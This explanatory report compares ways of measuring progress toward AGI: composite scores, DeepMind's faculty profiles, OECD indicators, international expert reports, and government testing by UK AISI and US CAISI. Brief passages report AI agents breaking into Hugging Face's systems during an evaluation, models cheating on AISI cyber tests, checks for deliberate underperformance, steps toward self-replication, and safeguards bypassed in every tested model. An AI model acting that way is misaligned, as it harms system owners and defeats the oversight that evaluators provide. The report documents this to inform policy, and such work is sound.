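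The closest thing to an update is a forecast. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sorted the points GPT-5 missed by how hard they would be to gain, and expected ordinary engineering to supply most of them. Only long-term memory storage seemed to need a breakthrough, which they thought would be no bigger than the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

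### What an average can hide

A system can score 90% overall and still have the "amnesia" that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. A total above 95% rules this out, because a system that loses fewer than 5 points must earn more than half the points in every domain. But it could still lack a narrow ability. Planning is worth only 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, so a system that could not plan at all could score 99%.

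The total also depends on how researchers divide and weight the domains. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped write the definition, has elsewhere listed long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. If the score combined them and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would get 61%. If storage instead stayed separate and counted double, with the other nine domains counting proportionally less, GPT-5 would get 51%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable.

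In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to using an ordinary average because it lets strengths offset weaknesses. Decision theorists call this property compensability. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, because a system that forgets everything cannot make up for it by being better at algebra.

#### The generalised mean

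Fourati's remedy uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable setting called *p*. For *n* domain scores, s₁ to sₙ, each expressed as a number between 0 and 1, the formula is:

AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give the weakest scores more influence. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, so mathematicians use its limit there, which is the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores). At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls toward minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. A system that scored 90% in one domain and 10% in another would get 50% under the arithmetic mean, 30% under the geometric mean and 18% under the harmonic mean.

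No single value of *p* is obviously right, so Fourati averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

Integrated score = ½ × ∫ AGIₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

On a graph of AGIₚ against *p*, this is the area under the curve divided by the width of the range. A system with equal scores in every domain keeps the same result throughout, while an uneven one drops steeply as *p* falls. Fourati calculates an integrated score of 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58%. (The second average is one point higher than the published total.)

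#### Nine domains at 80% and one at zero

Suppose that Ledger, the hypothetical office-work system, scores 80% in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 80 + 0) ÷ 10, or 72%. Its geometric mean is zero, because that mean is calculated by multiplying the scores together. Ranked by geometric mean, Ledger would be no higher than a system that scored zero in all ten domains.

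To avoid this, Fourati replaces any zero with 0.000001. The geometric mean is then (0.8⁹ × 0.000001)^(1/10), or about 21%. The integrated score with the same substitution is about 31%. The next table compares Ledger with a version that has a little memory and with a perfectly even system.

| Domain scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Integrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 80%, one at 0% | 72% | 21% (0% without the floor) | 31% |
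| Nine at 80%, one at 10% | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| All ten at 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |

The arithmetic mean barely distinguishes the three systems, as Fourati complains. But the stricter measures can exaggerate small improvements. Ledger's integrated score doubles when its memory goes from nothing to a tenth of the human standard, although so little memory might hardly make it more useful to its clients. A government tracking this score would see a sudden jump in measured progress toward AGI when a company added a poor memory to an otherwise unchanged product.

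The size of the floor also affects the score far more than it should. Ledger's geometric mean would be 41% with a floor of one thousandth and 10% with a floor of one billionth. Fourati suggests that the floor can represent the smallest competence a test can detect, but its value is an assumption rather than a measurement.

It is also unclear at which level to apply the formula. The ten domain scores are ordinary sums of scores for narrower abilities, and they hide zeros too. Fourati shows that GPT-5's 70% in on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19% under a weighted geometric mean, because it scored zero for adaptation. Anyone who divides human abilities finely enough will eventually find one that a system lacks, and the strict measures will then lower the system's score sharply.

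Fourati defends the integrated score by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard visual puzzles on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the two percentages have no common unit and there is no reason to expect them to match. Fourati also applied the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks and got 67% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. That figure cannot be compared with GPT-5's 24% because it comes from different tasks. Fourati warns against reading any such number as progress toward AGI unless the tests cover all the essential abilities.

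It may be better to start with the decision the score has to inform. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that an average that lets strengths offset weaknesses may be acceptable for describing a system, but not where a single failure would be disqualifying. A health ministry that wanted a system to follow patients for years could set a minimum standard for long-term memory, and would then not need to choose between the scores of 72% and 31%.

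### DeepMind's comparison with a human sample

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out DeepMind's newer scheme, which produces no total. They criticise earlier efforts for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking solid data on how people perform. Their list has ten faculties, of which eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
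- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and switching between ways of thinking

The remaining two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each require several of the basic ones. Attention and metacognition have no domain of their own in the ten-domain score. Speed, which makes up a tenth of that score, is not one of DeepMind's faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

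A tester would give an AI system many tasks for each of ten faculties, keeping the questions private so that developers could not train on them. An independent party would check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the tester would calculate the percentage of people whom the system outperforms, estimate the uncertainty, and report the ten results as a profile.

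The proposed human sample is demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Under the 2023 levels, a system had to match the median person with legal skills to be Competent on a test of legal knowledge. Few people in the new sample would have any legal training, so a system could beat the median with a rather poor knowledge of the law. The "50th percentile" is therefore a very different standard in each DeepMind scheme.

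In another respect, the new standard is higher than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching the abilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the system may outscore one half of the sample at reasoning and a different half at social cognition. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (½¹⁰) would score above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but most people in the sample would probably still fail the test.

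#### What the profile leaves out

Burnell and colleagues want a system's response speed to be measured separately from its profile, along with propensities such as how willing it is to take risks and how well it follows human values. Two systems with the same profile could therefore differ greatly in safety. The profile covers creativity only through related abilities such as flexible thinking, and the first version of the framework does not treat touch and smell in detail. A good profile also cannot replace a trial in the system's intended job, because researchers have yet to establish how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

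The scheme is also still a plan. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. DeepMind is working with academic researchers to fill those gaps.

It is harder to decide how to score a system that uses tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge only what it accomplishes. If Ledger's maker added a searchable archive of past cases, Ledger could earn credit for memory under this approach, provided it kept track of information as well as people do. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the archive a workaround that hides a missing ability, since they make that criticism of AI systems that rely on external search. A ministry that cares mainly about results might prefer DeepMind's approach, but testers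 would still have to decide which tools to allow in each test. For example, letting a system look up historical events on the internet would test its ability to search and reveal little about its memory.

### Does a theory of human abilities suit machines?

The ten-domain score and DeepMind's faculties both rely on research about people. This is useful in practice because psychologists developed CHC theory before the argument over AGI began. As Aguilera Briones points out, its structure prevents anyone from quietly dropping the domains in which a favoured system does badly. But the theory's long record with people is not evidence that researchers later chose the right way to adapt the tests to machines or weight the results.

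A test may also measure something different in a machine than in a person. When psychologists compare groups of people, such as speakers of different languages, they check that the test measures the same thing in each group, a requirement called measurement invariance. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that without such a check, researchers cannot treat a model's score on a human test as equivalent to a person's.

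A low test score can have different causes in people and AI models. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people complete patterns of shapes, a person with normal eyesight who does badly probably has trouble finding the rule. Khoja and Hiscott report that AI models did worse than most people when given the problems as pictures, but that the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher, and beat most people, when given the same problems as text. The models could often find the rule but could not interpret the pictures properly. A funding agency that took the low score as a sign of poor reasoning might pay for research on reasoning when the system needed better vision.

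Among tests designed for people, questionnaires fail most strikingly when given to language models. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, describes a study in which Meyer and others gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often include opposite statements, like "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one statement tend to disagree with its opposite, but models that agreed more with one also agreed more with the other. This response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

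These results cast less doubt on ability scores than on personality scores, because ability questions have right answers. A habit of agreeing can distort a personality test, but it will not help a model solve an equation. Still, the questionnaires show that a test that has worked well on people for decades can fail badly on machines, so researchers need to check the ability tests too.

Some evidence suggests that machine abilities are structured partly like human ones. Reynolds cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on 12 tests, in which models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, as people do. But the narrower groups of abilities beneath this general pattern had no clear interpretation, so the study does not support the particular domains of CHC theory. The general pattern may also change over time. In Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, a single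 common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. Four benchmarks are too few to show what the new structure is. Unlike a theory of human abilities, a theory of machine abilities might have to allow for the structure changing as new models are released.

Burnell and colleagues share some of these doubts. They think some aspects of human cognition probably will not matter for AI, and they expect to revise their list as systems develop abilities that people lack.

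Testers can still use CHC theory as a checklist to make sure they examine memory and hearing as well as mathematics, and it doesn't need to describe how a machine works to serve that purpose. Reynolds stresses that stronger claims need their own evidence, including any claim that a score predicts how a system will perform at work. To test such a prediction, researchers would need domain scores for many separately developed systems and those systems' results on the same real tasks. Ten-domain scores have been published for two models, both from the same company.

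## How do international bodies rate what AI can do?

Governments that cannot test AI systems themselves can draw on three international assessments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, rates AI against human abilities on nine scales. The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI for about 30 countries. A United Nations panel of 40 experts, created in 2025, does similar work for all UN members. Only the OECD suggests how its results could show that AGI has arrived.

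### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after five years of work. They come from its education research centre, which wants to know how AI will change jobs and what schools should teach. The OECD explains in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* that benchmark scores mean little to most officials, and that the tests quickly become too easy for new systems. Human abilities change very slowly, so a scale that ends at full human ability should stay useful for longer.

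Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Ideally, people and machines would take the same formal tests at every level. Such tests don't exist for many abilities, so the experts also used competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement.

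The evidence is much better for some abilities than for others. For vision, the OECD's experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring ones that worked fairly well. Half were at level 2 and only three at level 4. The experts also judged 32 component skills using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. For robots that handle objects, they found 11 benchmark tasks, but nothing that fully covered levels 4 and 5. Creativity had no comprehensive benchmark, so its rating is based on well-known examples.

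The experts finished their ratings in November 2024. The table combines the results from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* with examples of what level 5 would require.

| Ability | Rating, November 2024 | Example of a system at that level | Example of level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT | Learning any language from a small sample |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Fitting into any social setting |
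| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based logistics planners | Solving messy problems that span law, medicine and science |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing system | Writing an acclaimed international bestseller |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The best language models | Deciding when to delegate or abandon a long task |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Doing scientific research |
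| Vision | 3 | The vision system of an advanced driverless car | Coping with any scene a person could |
| Manipulation | 2 | A factory robot arm | Helping a person to dress |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots | Helping disabled people at home |

These numbers are ranks, so level 3 does not mean three-fifths of the way to human ability, and an average of the nine ratings would mean very little. The experts put what AI could already do in the lower levels and what it could not yet do reliably in the upper ones. The OECD acknowledges that this is partly why every rating is a 2 or a 3.

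#### The language scale, level by level

The language scale combines six things: how well a system handles meaning, which forms of language it can use (such as speech and writing), how many languages it works in, and how well it uses knowledge, reasons and learns.

- At level 1, a system matches keywords in written text, in one language, by following rules that people wrote. Basic web search is the typical task.
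- At level 2, it produces grammatical sentences, draws on a single body of text and handles two forms of language in the most widely used languages. Developers may have to redesign and retrain it to improve it. Apple's Siri was at the low end of this level.
- At level 3, it reliably gets the meaning right, draws on many bodies of text and shows some logic and social reasoning. It works in a variety of languages, and developers can improve it with further training. It can mark essays, for example.
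- At level 4, it interprets what people say in context, has knowledge on the scale of the whole web, and works in some languages for which little training text exists. It also learns continuously. The typical task is dialogue.
- At level 5, it catches tone and humour, thinks critically about events as they happen and never stops learning. Describing videos automatically is one of the typical tasks.

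Real systems rarely move up in all six respects at once. GPT-4o could hold a conversation, the typical task for level 4, but it often made things up and reasoned poorly. The experts placed it on the border between levels 2 and 3 and gave it a 3.

That decision depended on a rule that the OECD states in two ways. According to its overview, a system must reliably have "most aspects" of the ability described at a level. According to its methods chapter, AI ranked at a level can simulate "all aspects" of the ability up to that level. GPT-4o qualifies for its 3 only under the first rule. Ledger, the hypothetical office-work system, might reach level 4 under the first rule but could not under the second, because it has no lasting memory and so does not learn continuously. The American definitions of AGI also differ over "most" and "all".

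#### Level 5 as a test for AGI

The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. It considers this more practical than DeepMind's highest level, at which a system outperforms everyone, because an official can read a description of what AI can and cannot do without interpreting test results.

The nine ratings do not all describe the same system. *From PISA to AI*, the OECD's introduction to the indicators, puts rule-based systems at level 2 for problem solving and language models only at level 1. It also gives AlphaZero the top rating for creativity. If the ratings continue to track the best system in each field, all nine could reach level 5 while the best translator and the best robot nurse were still separate products. The benchmark should also require a single system to reach level 5 on every scale.

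That condition makes the OECD's standard far more demanding than most definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their score, and Senator Rounds's bill refers only to cognitive tasks. Under the OECD's benchmark, a system that could do any office job would not be AGI if it could not help someone put on a coat. The human standard also varies between scales. Level 5 vision matches ordinary human sight, but level 5 creativity matches "world-class human creators", and the OECD accepts that it needs to make these comparisons more consistent.

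The scales are also inconsistent about how hard some problems are. Language models should stop inventing facts at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but critical evaluation of one's own knowledge already appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD may harmonise these descriptions in a later version, which could change a rating even if AI itself had not changed. Anyone comparing two editions would therefore need to check the wording as well as the numbers.

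#### The missing update

The OECD planned to release the first update to its indicators at the beginning of 2026 and to start a monthly survey of experts that year. In early 2026 it was still collecting material. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* named keeping the indicators current as one of two priorities for the year. In June 2026 the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, showed no revised ratings, and none seem to have come out since.

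The OECD has made progress on its other priority, linking the indicators to jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper from May 2026, compares AI's abilities on the nine scales with those each occupation requires. AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of administrative work and routine information processing, and is furthest from meeting those of jobs that depend on judgement, responsibility and understanding people. A labour ministry could use this to decide which occupations to examine first. But if the paper relies on the ratings from 2024, it will understate how exposed some occupations are now.

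### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned a regular scientific review of AI, the *International AI Safety Report*. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, 96 experts produced it under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning. More than 100 contributed to the second edition, published on 3 February 2026.

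Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a representative to an advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*). The experts make no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same document.

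The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well people manage those risks. General-purpose AI suits a review of evidence better than AGI would, because it already exists and scientists can study it. Two contributors can agree on how well a model writes software even if one expects AGI in three years and the other thinks the concept is confused. Because of this focus, the report does not rate how close AGI is or give a date for its arrival.

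The report also has no numerical scale like the OECD's for the strength of evidence. It expresses uncertainty in prose and describes disagreements instead of settling them. The 2025 edition recorded that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI, some consider it likely, and others think it is fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is an honest account of the field, though an official setting a budget may find it hard to use. An average of the experts' views would be easier to quote but would hide how widely they disagree.

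The 2026 edition describes rapid progress, especially in mathematics, coding and working autonomously. In 2025, for example, AI systems achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems and completed some programming tasks that would take a person several hours, according to the launch announcement carried by AAP (2026). The same systems still failed at some tasks that look simple. The experts call this pattern "jagged", and Hendrycks and colleagues found the same unevenness when they scored GPT-5.

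### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and later confirmed its 40 members. Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* compares it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. The members come from every region, including the United States and China as well as countries that rarely influence AI policy, such as Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They serve in a personal capacity, and UN News (2026) describes their role as "scientific rather than regulatory". Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

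The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel (2026) describes the report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect each member to endorse every point. This helps explain how 40 people could finish it in four months. The resolution that created the panel limits it to civilian matters, so it may not study military AI. It therefore cannot help answer what AGI would mean for national defence, the question Congress gave the Pentagon's steering committee.

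The preliminary report mentions AGI in passing, in a list of terms that people have used for AI. Its main subject is general-purpose AI, because companies already deploy it on a large scale. The panel expects "self-improving agents" in the long term but gives no date.

The panel says much more about the pace of progress, which it thinks has not slowed and may be accelerating. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, it rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel also uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon had been doubling every 6.6 months, but since October 2024 it has doubled every 4.6 months. METR's tasks come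 from software engineering and research, so the figure may not apply to nursing or law.

AI still has limitations, particularly in reliability, physical work and all but the most widely used languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An Ethiopian health minister could not learn about a failure like that from a single rating for language, such as the OECD's 3.

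Wording agreed by consensus can also be bland. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. Salvaggio fears that governments that copy the definition will also pay too little attention to developers in their policies. The omission is less serious because the panel discusses companies' decisions at length elsewhere in the report, but people often reuse definitions without the surrounding text.

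### How independent are they?

All three projects give experts considerable freedom from governments. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a scientific panel needs both political legitimacy and credible science, and can lose its authority if it neglects either. The UN panel has the broadest political backing of the three, so it also has the most governments to keep satisfied.

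International bodies' ratings of AI are not fully independent of AI companies. The UN panel points out that developers design most safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Experts who rely on the same company data can sincerely agree and all be wrong in the same way.

The assessments are not fully independent of one another. Bengio leads two of them, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several important points, including the mathematics medals and the difficulty of making policy before there is enough evidence. When these two agree, their agreement does not amount to two separate confirmations. The OECD's ratings come from a different group using a different method, so they would be a better check on the other two if they were more recent.

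### Which would a minister use?

The OECD's indicators suit education and employment ministers, who need to compare AI with the skills that people learn and are paid for. The indicators describe AI's present abilities, unlike the OECD's separate scenarios for 2030, and their descriptions are concrete enough to use in a meeting. The International AI Safety Report would be more useful to a security minister because it connects abilities to risks such as cyberattacks.

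The UN panel may matter most to countries that have no other source of information about AI capabilities. It reports that most governments lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions about governing AI. For officials in those countries, a free report by scientists from every region is probably more useful than a slightly newer one from a company in California.

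### Is expert consensus out of date when it appears?

The first International AI Safety Report is an example of how new results can make an assessment outdated before it is published. The report was written by early December 2024. Before it came out at the end of January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than earlier models' results in programming and abstract reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, had to add a note about them at the front.

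The OECD's delay was longer, with seven months between the final ratings and their release. At the UN panel's faster rate of doubling, the time horizon would have grown by a factor of 2^(7 ÷ 4.6), or about 2.9, during those months. By December 2026 the ratings were 25 months old, and the same calculation gives growth of about 43 times, or 14 times at the older, slower rate. These figures apply only to the kind of task METR uses, and not to abilities such as robotic dexterity. But the problem-solving rating, which put language models at level 1, is now out of date.

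The leaders of the International AI Safety Report accept the criticism. In October 2025 they published a first "Key Update" alongside an article for Transformer titled *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Models that reason step by step were a novelty when the first edition appeared, and nine months later millions of people used them every day. A second update, on managing risks, followed in November. In AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio says the aim is to give decision-makers timely information between editions.

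The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has taken the same approach. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), published in an unedited advance version on 21 September, found that the agents had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed them to do so. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

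Updates like these partly answer the objection by showing that a large group of experts can agree within weeks or months if the subject is narrow enough. They are less useful to a government that wants to know the overall level of AI, because experts would have to review many abilities at once. The OECD would have to revisit nine scales, several of which lack good tests at the upper levels, and this may be why its update is late. Even the first Key Update came more than eight months after the report it updated, long enough for METR's time horizon to more than triple at the faster rate.

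The delay also matters more for some findings than for others. A benchmark score can be obsolete within weeks. The UN panel's points about measurement should last much longer, including its warnings that models may have memorised the answers to public tests and may recognise when they are being tested. An official can reasonably rely on a year-old consensus report for such warnings, but should check the date of the evidence before quoting any of its scores. To find out what a model released last month can do, the official needs someone who has tested it, and most countries have nobody able to run such tests.

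## What do government test institutes measure?

Government test institutes measure whether AI models have particular abilities that matter for national security, such as breaking into a computer network or planning a laboratory experiment. Neither the British nor the American institute publishes a measure of how close AI is to AGI. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in 10 other countries. The American institute's best-known publications compare Chinese models with American ones. The European Union's regulator has a legal right to inspect models, which AISI lacks.

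### How a public test works

The company that owns a model usually lets a test institute send it tasks over the internet, sometimes before the public can use it. AISI tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, shortly before its launch, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. This version had its cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure what the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

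The institute also has to choose tasks. The simplest are sets of questions that a computer can mark. Others ask for a long piece of work, such as instructions for a chemistry experiment, or put the model in a simulated environment and let it act. The November test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI had planted a weak point in each of its earlier networks for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having no planted route, so a model had to find one that the designers had missed.

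Testers then try to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They write instructions, supply tools and decide how much computation the model may use. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), staff spent two weeks improving the test setup around one model, and its cyber score rose by nearly 10 percentage points with no change to the model. With the better setup, the model also needed only about 13% as much generated and processed text to reach a 25% success rate. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limit on computation changed both the scores and how fast the best models appeared to be improving, so a low score may mean that the testers stopped too early.

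AISI interprets the scores by comparing them with human performance. It gave its science questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience. For cyber and software tasks, it relies on experts' estimates of how long a skilled person would need. Estimates are easier to collect but more likely to be wrong, so a claim that a model can do "hour-long" tasks is less reliable than a claim that it outscored a group of biologists.

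AISI usually runs each task 10 times per model, then averages the success rates across tasks. Suppose a model attempts four tasks and succeeds 10, 7, 3 and 0 times out of 10. Its average is 50%, although it always completes one task and never completes another. AISI measures uncertainty with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Here the standard deviation is about 0.44, so the standard error is about 22 percentage points. With 100 tasks and a similar spread of results, it would be about 4 points.

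Staff also need to read the record of what a model did, because a model can get the right result in the wrong way. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

### What AISI has found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the institute's latest general assessment. It combines two years of tests on more than 30 systems, the newest from October 2025.

| Area | Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
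|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Success on tasks for someone with 1–3 years' experience | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Cyber | Length of task that a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Biology | Score on open-ended questions, relative to PhD holders | 40% lower (2022) | 60% higher |
| Autonomy | Success on software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
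| Autonomy | Success on simplified steps toward self-replication | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Safeguards | Expert time needed to defeat a model's protections against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

AISI wrote very hard biology questions, so the PhD holders scored only 38%. The best models scored 60% higher than that, or about 61%. They did far better than a typical specialist but still got more than a third of the test wrong. On questions about what to do when an experiment fails, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%.

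AISI also tested whether this knowledge helps people by asking non-experts to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used a leading model as for those who had only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean a success rate of about 54% for the model group. For an official worried about biological weapons, this study is more useful than the question scores because it measures what a person can do with the model. But it still measures writing, and a successful experiment takes more than a feasible protocol. In separate internal studies, AISI found that novices with access to a model could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

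The self-replication figure from the autonomy tests is less alarming than it sounds because AISI split the process of an AI copying itself across the internet into separate, simplified tasks, such as buying computing power or passing an identity check. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete every step in sequence without being noticed. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models had deliberately underperformed. It found no model reasoning openly about doing so, though models could underperform when told to.

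Safeguards improved, but AISI found a way around the protections of every system it tested. A model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack, so more capable models were not reliably safer. These tests measure a company's precautions rather than its technology, and a government could reasonably care about the results whatever it believes about AGI.

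Much of the cyber section is now out of date. In 2025, models rarely got past the first of nine stages in one of AISI's simulated networks. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," as quoted by Constantin. Because the two newer models succeeded on every completed attempt, their results now differ only in time and cost. The median successful attempt took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

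### What AISI says about AGI

AISI considers it plausible that "in the coming years" the trend will lead to "capabilities widely acknowledged as Artificial General Intelligence". It gives no date or probability, and it tells readers not to treat the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a forecast. Its glossary defines AGI as a possible future system that "matches or surpasses humans across most cognitive tasks". This is close to Senator Rounds's definition without the word "potential", and it likewise doesn't say how to count tasks. "Widely acknowledged" is a different standard from the glossary's, because it depends on what people agree to call AGI.

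AISI's tests could not settle the question under either standard, because the institute chooses which abilities to test by the risk they create. If it tested Ledger, the hypothetical office-work system, it would check whether Ledger could attack a network or write experiment code. It would have little reason to examine Ledger's accounts and contracts, and might never notice that Ledger cannot store new memories. In late 2025 AISI approached the question more directly, though by collecting opinions rather than measurements, when it interviewed experts about what prevents AI from automating most cognitive work.

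AISI's most important statement on AGI so far is a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of it to a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. The passages he read don't use the term AGI. AISI wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is accelerating development. It said that how far this would go is "highly uncertain", including whether AI could build better AI without any human involvement, which is the milestone in research-based definitions of AGI. AISI also believes, again with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them. The letter gives ministers an early warning that no score in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides, but they have to rely on AISI's judgement because the quoted passages contain no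 test result that an outsider could check.

### American tests of Chinese models

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. By October 2026 its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with the White House's new vocabulary, but it published the evaluations below under the old name. Its mandate covers the abilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the use of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and security weaknesses or foreign influence in adversaries' systems. It is also the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested.

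Its published comparisons follow from that mandate:

| Chinese model | Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 and two other DeepSeek models | 2025 | 19 benchmarks, against four American models | Behind on almost every benchmark, most of all in software engineering and cyber |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Released November 2025 | Cyber, software, science and mathematics | Best Chinese model at release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
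| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Benchmarks in five domains | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber only, jointly with AISI | Well behind the leading American models |

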